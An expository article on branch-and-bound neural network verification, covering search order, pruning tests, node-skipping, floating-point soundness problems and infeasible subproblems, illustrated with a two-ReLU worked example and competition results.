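# Node selection, pruning and early termination in neural network verification search

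## The search tree and its open subproblems

Neural network verification is the task of either proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region or finding an input there on which it fails. Testing can find a failing input, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the region normally contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a failing input.

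The strongest complete verifiers use branch and bound, a method from mathematical optimisation. They split a hard problem into subproblems and discard those they can prove contain no counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing entrants were again of this type. Such a verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which takes up memory. It must choose which subproblem to work on next and determine when it can discard one and when it can stop the search.

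### The question as a sign

The networks here alternate between a linear step (a weighted sum plus a constant) and a ReLU, the function max(z, 0) applied to each neuron's input z. A ReLU is active when z is at least 0, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network reduces to one linear function.

A verification question consists of a network, an input region, and a property of the output. Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires that when the network labels an image correctly, the label stays the same under every change that alters each pixel by at most some small ε.

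In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) put all such questions into one form. If the property requires a weighted sum of the outputs to exceed a number d, they append a layer that computes the weighted sum minus d. The network then has a single output, the margin, and the property holds on a region if the margin is positive for every input in it. For a property that joins several inequalities with "and", the margin is the smallest of the individual margins; for "or", it is the largest. Robustness is an "and" property, so its margin is the correct label's smallest lead over any other label. The verifier only needs to determine whether the minimum margin over the region is positive, not its exact value.

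A network with two ReLUs, adapted from a toy example of Bunel and colleagues, is enough to show most of what follows. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−2, 2], and it computes

- *s* = x1 + x2
- *a* = max(*s*, 0)
- *b* = max(−*s* − 1, 0)
- *y* = −*a* − *b*

The output depends only on *s*, which runs from −4 to 4, so the true minimum can be worked out by hand. For *s* ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and *y* = −*s*, which falls to −4 at *s* = 4. For *s* between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output 0, so *y* = 0. Below −1, only the second ReLU is active, and *y* = *s* + 1 falls to −3 at *s* = −4. The minimum of *y* is therefore −4, at the corner (2, 2).

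Property A requires *y* > −5. Its margin is *y* + 5, which never drops below 1, so A is true. Property B requires *y* > −3.5, and its margin *y* + 3.5 reaches −0.5 at (2, 2), so B is false. The inputs that violate B form a triangle in that corner, where x1 + x2 is at least 3.5. The triangle covers 1/128 of the square, so uniform random sampling would need 128 draws on average to hit it.

Verifying a network by hand means going through the combinations of ReLU states, and there can be 2^K of them for K ReLUs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that solvers that treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases may likewise make exponentially many calls to the underlying linear solver. The problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every instance. They hope to avoid examining most of the combinations.

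### False alarms, and what a split removes

A verifier replaces the exact network with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all the network's true behaviours on the region and possibly some impossible ones. Minimising the margin over this larger set takes little compute and gives a lower bound on the true margin.

Interval arithmetic gives the crudest version. In the example, *s* lies in [−4, 4], so *a* lies in [0, 4]. The input of the second ReLU, −*s* − 1, lies in [−5, 3], so *b* lies in [0, 3]. Combining the largest values of *a* and *b* gives *y* ≥ −4 − 3 = −7. This bound is correct but too loose to prove property A, which needs *y* to stay above −5. No input can reach both largest values, because *a* = 4 requires *s* = 4 and *b* = 3 requires *s* = −4. The relaxation treats the two neurons as independent, so the −7 is a false alarm. A lower bound on the margin proves the property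 if it is positive and leaves it undecided if it is negative.

The verifier Planet uses a tighter relaxation that encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output must be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). An older verifier, Reluplex, uses only the constant u as the upper bound. In the example, Reluplex's relaxation still allows *y* = −7. The triangles give *a* ≤ (*s* + 4)/2 and *b* ≤ 3(4 − *s*)/8, so *a* + *b* ≤ 3.5 + *s*/8, which is at most 4. That yields *y* ≥ −4, the exact minimum, and proves property A without any search. This rarely happens on larger networks, because the slack at one layer feeds into the next. The example uses interval bounds from here on so that there is a search tree to examine.

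When the bound is too weak, the verifier picks a ReLU whose state is still undecided on the region and splits the problem into two copies. One copy adds the condition that the ReLU is active, and the other adds the condition that it is inactive. Each added condition is called a split constraint. Within each copy, that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's relaxation error as the area between its linear bounds and the true ReLU. For neuron *a*, that area is 8 under the triangle relaxation and 0 in both copies after a split. The other neurons still have relaxation error, but a good bounding method can use the new constraint to reduce it.

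Every input makes the ReLU either active or inactive, so any counterexample to the original remains in one of the two copies. If both copies are free of counterexamples, so is the original. The same holds for the other common kind of split, which cuts the range of one input in half. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the two kinds neuron splits and input splits. They also point out that a simple bounding pass treats each neuron independently and so cannot use what a split on one neuron implies for another, as the example will show.

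A split usually raises the bound or leaves it unchanged. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on five image classifiers. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a subproblem to one of its children left the bound at least as high as before. The exceptions arise because α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes of its linear bounds again after each split, so the child's relaxation need not lie inside the parent's. Although drops are rare, a long path may still contain one. On the worst of the five networks, only 72.3% of root-to-leaf paths had no drop, compared with more than 97% on each of the other four.

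### The loop

Repeated splitting produces a tree whose root is the original question. Every other node, or subproblem, is the original question restricted by the split constraints on the path from the root. A subproblem is open if the verifier has created it but has neither closed nor split it. The frontier is the set of subproblems open at a given moment. Closing, or pruning, a subproblem means discarding it because the verifier has proved that it contains no counterexample.

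Bunel and colleagues describe the search as a loop over the frontier that, in its general form, finds the minimum margin. The loop keeps a global upper bound, which is the lowest margin among the inputs tried so far, and a global lower bound, which is the smallest lower bound in the frontier.

1. Pick an open subproblem and remove it from the frontier.
2. Split it into two or more children.
3. Bound each child from both sides. The lower bound comes from a relaxation. For the upper bound, the margin at any one input of the child will do, because the minimum cannot be higher than that.
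4. If a child's upper bound beats the global one, replace the global one and discard every stored subproblem whose lower bound now lies above it.
5. Store the child in the frontier if its lower bound is below the global upper bound; otherwise discard it.

The loop ends when the two global bounds are within a small tolerance of each other.

For a yes/no question this is more than the verifier needs, and a single change simplifies it: start the global upper bound at 0 instead of infinity. Step 5 then discards any child whose lower bound is above 0, which is just the condition that the child contains no counterexample. And as soon as step 3 turns up an input with a negative margin, the search can stop, since that input already refutes the property. How far below zero the margin could go no longer matters. (An earlier paper from the same group, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues' *A Unified View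 of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, already contained both the loop and the shortcut.)

The loop leaves three choices open. The exploration order determines which subproblem step 1 takes; Bunel and colleagues' implementation takes the one with the smallest lower bound. The branching rule determines which neuron or input range step 2 splits. The third choice is how to compute the bounds, which usually takes more computation than any other part of a round.

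Published versions also differ in when they compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues bound each child as soon as they create it, so every subproblem in their frontier already has a bound. Ren and colleagues present a version that stores children without bounding them and computes each bound only when the subproblem comes off the queue. Their frontier can contain subproblems that one quick calculation would have closed, and its subproblems have no bounds of their own by which to rank them.

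### Three ways for the search to end

If the frontier becomes empty, the verifier has closed every piece of the region, so the property holds and the instance is certified. If the verifier finds a concrete counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the real network violates the property, the instance is falsified regardless of what remains in the frontier. If time or memory runs out while subproblems remain in the frontier, there is no verdict, however many subproblems the verifier has closed, because any of the open ones could contain a counterexample.

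Time limits vary a lot. Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours and 20 GB of memory per property in most of their experiments. In the 2026 competition, whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, such as 116 seconds per question for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers. A correct answer earned 10 points, whether the property held or not. A timeout, an error or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

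On the competition's regular track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, out of 3,373 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, looks for a counterexample by gradient search, then tries to prove the property with bounds on the whole region, and never splits. It refuted 1,007 properties, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, since α,β-CROWN also has tighter bounds and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on a CPU. Still, a larger gap in proofs is expected, because a proof has to cover the whole region, while a counterexample can sometimes be found without a search tree.

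Some questions remain unresolved even with a time limit much longer than those 20 or 116 seconds. The proposer of one benchmark in the same competition ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about networks trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, including 14.33% of those for the worst of the six networks.

### The tree for property A

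In this version of the running example, the verifier uses interval bounds, and each split narrows the bounds of only the neuron it fixes. The verifier bounds the root first, since a good enough bound there would make the search unnecessary. It gets *y* ≥ −7, which is too low to prove property A, so it splits on *a*.

With *a* inactive, its output is 0. The interval for *b* is still [0, 3], so *y* ≥ −3. This is above −5, so the verifier closes this half. With *a* active, its output equals *s*, and the interval calculation still gives *s* an upper bound of 4. The interval for *b* is also unchanged, so the lower bound on *y* stays at −7. The frontier now holds only this subproblem, and the verifier splits it on *b*. With *b* inactive, *y* ≥ −4, so the verifier closes the node. With *b* active, the bound is still −7.

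```
root                              y >= -7   split on a
|-- a inactive                    y >= -3   closed
`-- a active                      y >= -7   split on b
    |-- a active, b inactive      y >= -4   closed
    `-- a active, b active        y >= -7   open
```

For property B, the five bounds on *y* stay the same, but the threshold they must exceed rises from −5 to −3.5. The half with *a* inactive still closes, with a margin of 0.5. The node with *a* active and *b* inactive no longer closes, because it contains the corner (2, 2), where *y* = −4 violates the property. A verifier that happens to evaluate the network at that corner can stop the search, regardless of the rest of the tree.

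Property A has no such shortcut because it is true, and proving it requires emptying the frontier. Four of the five nodes are dealt with. The last cannot be split because both its ReLUs are fixed, and its bound is still −7, the same as at the root.

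## Closing a subproblem with a lower bound

In the tree for property A, the verifier closed two subproblems with the pruning test, which discards a subproblem if the lower bound on its margin is above 0. The test is sound because no real input in the subproblem can have a margin below the bound.

Once a verifier closes a subproblem, it does not need to check any of the subproblem's descendants. A descendant only adds split constraints, so its inputs are a subset of its ancestor's, and none of them can have a negative margin. One positive lower bound on a subproblem with 20 undecided ReLUs may therefore let the verifier avoid checking about a million combinations of ReLU states.

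The final verdict also depends on the children of each split covering their parent completely, as the two halves of a ReLU split do. For less simple splits, this coverage must be proved. *FocusBranch* (2026), which deals with attacks that may alter only a limited number of pixels, splits the set of allowed images into smaller sets. Its lemmas establish that each child lies inside its parent and that the children together cover the parent.

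α,β-CROWN gets the number it tests from a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin on the region, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. Minimising a linear function over a box is easy because the minimum occurs where each input with a positive weight is at its lower end and each input with a negative weight is at its upper end. In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives a margin for property A of at least 1.5 − x1/8 − x2/8. Both weights are negative, so the minimum of this function is 1, at x1 = x2 = 2.

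Strictly speaking, a bound of exactly 0 should not close a subproblem, because an input with margin 0 already violates the property. Bunel and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both give pseudocode that discards such subproblems. These ties are rare, and requiring a bound greater than 0 avoids the problem.

### A threshold that stays at zero

When branch and bound searches for a minimum, it prunes against the lowest value found so far, which falls during the search. Suppose an optimiser minimises the margin of property A and first tries the input (0, 0), where the margin is 5. The half with *a* inactive has a lower bound of 2, so the optimiser has to keep it. After trying (2, 2), where the margin is 1, it can discard that half. A verifier compares that lower bound of 2 with 0 and closes the half immediately, whatever inputs it has tried.

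For a true property, the fixed threshold of 0 never makes pruning harder. The optimiser's threshold cannot fall below the true minimum margin, which is above 0, so a verifier can close every subproblem that the optimiser can discard, as well as those whose lower bound lies between 0 and the true minimum. For property A, a lower bound of 0.4 is enough for a verifier, but an optimiser would keep splitting because it could not yet rule out a margin of 0.4. For a false property, the optimiser's threshold eventually drops below 0, but only once the optimiser has found a counterexample, and a verifier would have stopped by then.

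### Stopping a bound computation early

Because only the sign of the lower bound matters, the verifier often doesn't have to compute the best bound its relaxation can give. Bunel and colleagues point out that it can instead solve a feasibility problem, checking whether the relaxation contains any point with an output below zero. If it contains none, the verifier can close the subproblem.

Verifiers that improve a bound step by step have a similar shortcut. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent. Every permitted choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound, so the ascent can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

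A simplified version works on the root of the running example. Both *a* ≤ 4 and the triangle's *a* ≤ (*s* + 4)/2 are valid there, and so is any weighted average of the two. If the triangle's line has weight λ and the constant has weight 1 − λ, and the bounds on *b* are weighted the same way, then *a* + *b* is at most 7 − 3λ and the margin of property A is at least 3λ − 2. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves this lower bound from −2 to 1, and any λ above 2/3 makes it positive, which closes the root. At λ = 0.7 the bound is 0.1, so the verifier can stop adjusting λ.

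It can also make sense to stop optimising a bound before it closes the subproblem. For property B the same calculation gives a bound of 3λ − 3.5, which never gets above −0.5. More generally, if a relaxation contains a point with a negative margin, optimising over that relaxation cannot close the subproblem, and splitting is a better use of the time. With adjustable slopes the relaxation changes from step to step, so the point has to belong to all of the relaxations. Stopping early leaves the subproblem in the frontier with a looser bound than it could have had, which matters if the verifier uses bounds to rank open subproblems.

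### When a violation involves several conditions

The property files in the 2026 verification competition describe counterexamples, not safe behaviour. According to Ladner and colleagues, each file can list several alternative ways to violate the property, and each alternative can require several conditions at once. To close a subproblem, the verifier must rule out every alternative, which it can do by showing that at least one condition in each alternative fails throughout the subproblem.

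Robustness is violated if any wrong label scores higher than the correct one, so each wrong label is a separate alternative with one condition. With ten labels, the verifier needs nine positive lower bounds to close a subproblem, one on the correct label's margin over each wrong label. If it gets only eight, the subproblem stays open, but those eight results remain valid in all its descendants, where only the ninth condition still has to be proved.

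When an alternative requires several conditions at once, one positive lower bound is enough to rule it out, but this test can fail to prove a property that holds. Suppose that in the running example a violation requires both *s* + 1 ≤ 0 and 1 − *s* ≤ 0. No input satisfies both, since *s* would have to be at most −1 and at least 1. Yet over the whole range from −4 to 4, each expression falls as low as −3, so neither bound is positive. Splitting on neuron *a* divides the range at *s* = 0, and the test then succeeds on both sides, because *s* + 1 is at least 1 when *s* ≥ 0 and 1 − *s* is at least 1 when *s* ≤ 0.

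A better bound makes the split unnecessary. The margin here is the larger of the two expressions, so it is at least their average, which is always 1. Bunel and colleagues' encoding can give this bound. They append a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, so that the verifier bounds the margin itself, and they convert such units into linear steps and ReLUs. For instance, the larger of u and v is v + max(u − v, 0). If the relaxation replaces that ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope 1/2, the result is the average of u and v.

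### Almost half of the bounds close nothing

A search tree starts as a single leaf. Each split turns one leaf into an internal node and adds two leaves, so the numbers of leaves and internal nodes both rise by one. A finished binary tree with L leaves therefore has L − 1 internal nodes, whatever its shape.

In a completed proof, the verifier has closed all L leaves of the search tree. If it bounded every node, it also computed L − 1 bounds that closed nothing, one for each internal node. Ren and colleagues list a tree of 2,535 nodes for one of their networks, which would mean 1,267 such bounds. A verifier that splits without computing these bounds may split subproblems it could already have closed. But if it could predict which nodes a bound will fail to close, it could skip the bounds for those nodes.

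Such a prediction is possible if bounds rise steadily along a path. With a fixed relaxation rule such as Planet's triangles, bounds can never fall, because a split shrinks the relaxation to a subset of the parent's and the minimum over a subset cannot be lower. α,β-CROWN lacks this guarantee because it optimises its slopes again at each node, but drops were rare in the trees that Ren and colleagues recorded. The share of drop-free paths on their worst network was low, but this overstates how often bounds drop, since a single drop near the root counts against every path below it. Most drops were also short-lived. In 69.1% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the network, the next node down had a higher bound than the node before the drop.

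Pruning remains sound when a child's lower bound drops below its parent's, because both bounds are valid. The parent's bound also applies to the child, so a verifier can keep the larger of the two. The drop can, however, mislead a search that skips nodes.

### Skipping nodes on the way down

Ren and colleagues treat each path as a nearly sorted list of bounds, negative near the root and positive further down. The verifier needs to find the first positive entry, which they call the boundary point. Ordinary branch and bound checks the entries one at a time. Both versions of their tool, BMiner, skip entries by splitting several ReLUs at once.

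The exponential version checks the current node, then nodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on levels further down until it finds a positive bound, and then runs a binary search between the last failure and the first success. The gradient-based version uses the sizes of the bounds as well as their signs. If the root has bound p₀ and a node at depth t has bound p, the straight line through the two values reaches zero at depth t·p₀/(p₀ − p). BMiner rounds this depth up, checks the node there, and repeats the estimate with the new value. It finishes with a binary search if a gap remains.

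On a hypothetical path, the bound rises with depth, from −10 at the root to −9 at depth 1, −0.4 at depth 9 and 1.5 at depth 10. Checking every node through depth 10 takes 11 bound computations. The exponential search takes nine, checking depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 10 and 9. The gradient-based search checks the root and depth 1, predicts depth 10 and finds a positive bound there. It then revises its estimate to depth 9 and finds a negative bound, which locates the boundary after four computations.

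Closing the node at the boundary deals with only one path. Suppose BMiner fixes three ReLUs at once by adding the conditions c1, c2 and c3, and the resulting node closes. The rest of the starting region consists of three pieces:

- the inputs that violate c1
- the inputs that satisfy c1 and violate c2
- the inputs that satisfy c1 and c2 and violate c3

BMiner must put all three into its queue. In general, a jump of k levels leaves k sibling paths to check, so BMiner searches for the exact boundary rather than accepting the first positive bound. If the node at depth 3 would already close but BMiner accepted one at depth 10, it would queue seven extra siblings, all inside a region it could have closed in one step. A drop in the bounds can cause this mistake. The proof stays valid because the pieces still cover the region, but it takes longer.

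Jumping also affects the branching rule. A verifier normally rescores the undecided neurons at every node and splits the best one. When BMiner jumps, it takes the highest-scoring neurons from a single ranking, so the scores used for later splits don't account for the earlier splits.

The experiment covered 500 problems, 100 on each of five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The exponential version cut α,β-CROWN's average time by only about 4%. The gradient-based version did better:

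| Network | Listed tree size | Paths without a drop | Average time | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 163 | 98.1% | −29.2% | −44.7% | +13.0% |
| Digits, 4 layers | 2,535 | 72.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | +16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 896 | 97.4% | −17.9% | −35.8% | +8.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 366 | 98.3% | −18.1% | −34.5% | +8.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 877 | 98.8% | −17.0% | −26.9% | +5.8% |

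In the reported range of 17% to 29%, the upper end comes from one small network, and the other four are all close to 18%. Frequent drops did not reduce the average saving on the four-layer digit network, but that network had the worst slowdown. Ren and colleagues attribute slowdowns to estimates that overshoot the boundary and force the search to backtrack.

Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to long paths. On one problem, the gradient-based search needed an average of 6.1 bound computations for paths of 16 to 40 splits, while the exponential search needed 11.0. But most paths had seven splits or fewer, and on those the gradient-based search needed 6.1 against 3.7. Multiplying the averages by the path counts gives nearly equal totals for all 1,959 paths, roughly 12,500 and 12,200. Ren and colleagues chose this problem because the gradient-based search did better on it, so the number of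 bound computations alone does not seem to explain its advantage.

The timings come from an eight-core CPU machine, and Ren and colleagues leave GPU parallelism to future work. α,β-CROWN usually bounds many subproblems together on a GPU, where skipping some of them may save less time.

### When rounding closes the wrong subproblem

The soundness argument assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Suppose a lower bound is the sum of 1, −0.00000001, −1 and 0.000000005. The exact total is slightly negative, so the subproblem should stay open. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, adding the first two terms gives 1. Subtracting 1 leaves 0, and adding the last term makes the total positive, so the verifier wrongly closes the subproblem. Running the network on a candidate counterexample shows whether it is wrong, but the ordinary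 search loop does not recheck closed subproblems.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately produced false robustness proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the whole question to the commercial solver Gurobi. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the verifier would only just certify it. Then they found the allowed input with the smallest margin and applied tiny random changes to make the real network misclassify it. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of the network's convolution step, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. On the CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded in 25 of 32 cases against a fast implementation known to have larger rounding errors, but in only 6 against another GPU implementation.

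Jia and Rinard searched for borderline images, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary proofs are wrong. They also tested final verdicts and did not trace an error to a particular closed subproblem. But a complete verifier is especially vulnerable to rounding errors, because it keeps splitting until even subproblems with margins very close to 0 have positive bounds. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones. The slack in its bounds protected it from rounding errors, but it could still be fooled with a network built for the purpose.

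A verifier can keep its bounds sound despite rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, and a proof for one implementation may not hold for another. Jia and Rinard argue that closing a subproblem only when its bound exceeds some small positive number gives no guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how large the error can be, and whoever supplies the network can rescale its outputs to make any fixed allowance too small.

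Other researchers have the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou. For each closed leaf, Marabou stores multipliers that combine the leaf's equations into a contradiction. In the paper's example, the equations combine into −2x1 + 2x2 − b = 0, where x1 is at least 2, x2 is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left side is therefore at most −2, so the equation has no solution.

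The checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaf proofs from 113 certified questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A more precise solver then confirmed that Marabou was right to close all 77 leaves, taking under 20 seconds for each question. This suggests that such a solver could be used to repair faulty proofs quickly. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, but the researchers had first switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce them.

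The checker can also make rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) offers a replacement whose core reasoning has been formally proved correct. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes checking multipliers in exact fractions, which takes time proportional to the size of the constraints. The proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

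Checking α,β-CROWN's bounds from outside is currently the more practical route. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, treats such verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export. Rebuilding α,β-CROWN's search inside Lean is unfinished. ACT, another entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds. This can expose programming errors, but a few samples will easily miss a violation as small as those Jia and Rinard constructed.

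Even an exact proof about the idealised network doesn't account for rounding in the deployed one. Verifying the floating-point program directly would close this gap, but available tools rarely can. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the program verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, solved only 162 of 912 tasks, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

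## Subproblems whose split constraints contradict each other

The last open leaf in the tree for property A requires both ReLUs to be active. For *a* this means *s* ≥ 0, and for *b* it means −*s* − 1 ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives −1 ≥ 0, so no input satisfies both. A subproblem is infeasible when no input satisfies all its split constraints.

Interval bounds don't reveal the contradiction, so the bound on *y* stays at −7. No ReLU is left to split, so a verifier with only these bounds can never close the leaf or finish proving a property that is true.

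A verifier can safely close an infeasible subproblem, because a set with no inputs contains no counterexample. Unlike a positive lower bound, infeasibility doesn't depend on the property. The same leaf is empty for property B, and it would stay empty if the network's output were any other function of *a* and *b*. A bound of −7 there doesn't indicate that the real network comes close to a violation.

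Infeasible combinations of ReLU states can far outnumber feasible ones. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches state along a straight line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions. But 20 ReLUs have 1,048,576 combinations of states, so almost all of them are infeasible. With 20 or more inputs, all of these combinations can be feasible, although restricting the inputs to a small region can still make some infeasible.

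### Linear programs and their certificates

The most direct check is to solve a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The solver reports if no point satisfies the constraints. On a fully split leaf the network is linear, so every split constraint is a linear inequality on the inputs, and the solver's answer is exact up to rounding.

A solver can also supply a proof. By Farkas's lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers combine them into a false statement such as −1 ≥ 0. These multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, are 1 and 1 for the open leaf. A solver is needed to find them, but they can be checked with only multiplication and addition, so Marabou stores multipliers of this kind for its closed leaves. Splits with a multiplier of 0 are not needed for the contradiction. A path of 20 splits may have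 a certificate that uses only two, and a verifier can then reuse that contradiction elsewhere in the tree.

Higher up the tree, some ReLUs are still undecided, and the linear program relaxes them. If the relaxation is empty, so is the subproblem, but an empty subproblem can have a nonempty relaxation. Suppose the running example had a second layer with two neurons whose inputs are *a* − 1 and *b* − 1, and the verifier fixed both as active. No network input achieves this, because *a* and *b* are never positive together. The triangle relaxation still allows *s* = 0 with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so the linear program stays feasible until the verifier also splits *a* or *b*.

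The drawback of checking infeasibility with Gurobi is that the solver is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) used it to tighten bounds inside a branch-and-bound search, with a limit of ten iterations per problem. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for the paper's own GPU method, and both had mean errors below 0.001. These times cover bound computation, not infeasibility checks alone, but the checks rely on the same solver.

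### Why bound propagation alone can get stuck

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN avoid linear programs by propagating linear bounds through the network. On the open leaf, this works better than intervals. With both ReLUs active, *y* = −*s* − (−*s* − 1) = 1, so the margin of property A is at least 6 and the verifier closes the leaf. It does not have to detect that the leaf is empty, although *y* = 1 implies this, since the real output never exceeds 0.

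This was a lucky cancellation. If the network's output is changed to *b* − *a*, its true minimum is −4, so the property that it stays above −5 holds. On the same leaf, however, the output becomes −2*s* − 1, which falls to −9 at *s* = 4. Bound propagation minimises this function over the whole input box without enforcing the constraint −*s* − 1 ≥ 0, so the leaf stays open with nothing left to split.

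Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proved that branch and bound on ReLUs is incomplete if bound propagation is its only test. Their counterexample has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical ReLUs, and its output is the first ReLU minus the second. The output is always 0, so the property "the output is never negative" holds. Splitting both ReLUs gives four leaves. The bound is exactly 0 on the two leaves where the ReLUs agree. On the two where they disagree, the output becomes x or −x and the bound is −1, which more splitting cannot improve because both ReLUs are already split.

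The leaf in that example requires x < 0 and x ≥ 0, which contradict each other only because the first inequality is strict. Linear programming solvers don't handle strict inequalities, so in practice they would replace x < 0 with x ≤ 0 and keep the single point x = 0. The output there is 0, so the linear program still proves the property. Xu and colleagues also proved that the search is complete if a linear program detects every infeasible leaf that has no splits left.

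### Multipliers on the split constraints

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the split constraints to bound propagation. Each split neuron gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. The verifier subtracts βz from the expression it is minimising if the split requires the neuron's input z to be at least 0, and adds βz if the split requires z to be negative. For inputs that satisfy the split, this can only lower the expression, so its minimum over the whole box is still a valid lower bound. For inputs that violate the split, the extra term raises the expression, which can raise the minimum.

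On the open leaf of the original network, equal multipliers β on the two constraints give

*y* − β*s* − β(−*s* − 1) = 1 + β.

The lower bound therefore grows without limit as β grows. This can happen only when the subproblem is infeasible, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed the output at any feasible input.

For the network with output *b* − *a*, let β₁ be the multiplier for *a* and β₂ the one for *b*. The expression becomes (β₂ − β₁ − 2)*s* + β₂ − 1. With both multipliers at 0, its minimum is −9, as before. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, it is −*s*, whose minimum of −4 is above −5, so the verifier can close the leaf. Setting β₂ = β₁ + 2 gives a bound of 1 + β₁, which again grows without limit as β₁ increases. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound on the margin is positive.

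If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as the linear program. For any given multipliers, a pass through the network has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary bound propagation and runs well on a GPU. Wang and colleagues adjust the multipliers with 20 steps of gradient ascent. If that is too few, the verifier may not detect that a subproblem is infeasible, which wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. They also show that if a fully split leaf is infeasible, using a line search to choose the length of each step guarantees that the bound eventually passes any threshold.

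Their experiments compared this verifier with the one from Xu and colleagues, using the same basic branching rule. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the average number of branches fell from 2,455 to 205. But the older verifier timed out on one of the 100 properties, and that run could account for much of its average. On the smallest network, the average rose from about 120,000 to 510,000 while timeouts fell from 17% to 6%. A faster verifier gets through more subproblems before timing out, so branch counts are hard to interpret when many runs don't finish.

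### ReLU states that follow from earlier splits

A verifier can sometimes avoid creating the infeasible subproblem. Once *a* is active, *s* is at least 0, so the input of *b* is at most −1 and *b* must be inactive. If the verifier fixes *b* without splitting it, the interval bound becomes *y* ≥ −4, which closes the node for property A. The tree then has three nodes instead of five.

In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020), Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues search for such implications systematically. For two undecided neurons in the same layer, they bound each neuron's input at the points where the other's is 0. In the running example, the input of *b* is 0 at *s* = −1, where the input of *a* is −1. The input of *a* is 0 at *s* = 0, where the input of *b* is also −1. Both values are negative, so the neurons cannot both be active. In a network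 with more inputs, these values become ranges, which interval arithmetic can bound. Other combinations of signs give the other possible implications.

Between consecutive layers, the test checks how the bounds on a neuron's input change when a neuron in the previous layer is inactive. Suppose the input has an upper bound of 3, which includes a contribution of 4 from one neuron in the previous layer. If that earlier neuron is inactive, the upper bound drops to −1, so the later neuron must be inactive too.

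Their verifier, Venus, passes the question to a mixed-integer solver, which uses a variable δ for each undecided ReLU, set to 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise. The implication in the running example becomes the constraint δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1, which removes one of the four combinations for this pair and therefore a quarter of all combinations in the network. The quarters removed by different constraints may overlap. Venus looks for dependencies during the search as well as at the start, because they are rare while most neurons are undecided. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of undecided neurons, reaching almost 500,000 in a layer with 1,000.

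Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was at least ten times faster than competing tools. Venus also splits the input region and computes tighter interval bounds, so the speedup cannot be attributed to dependencies alone. The Venus entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) used dependencies in its branching as well, to create subproblems with fewer undecided ReLUs.

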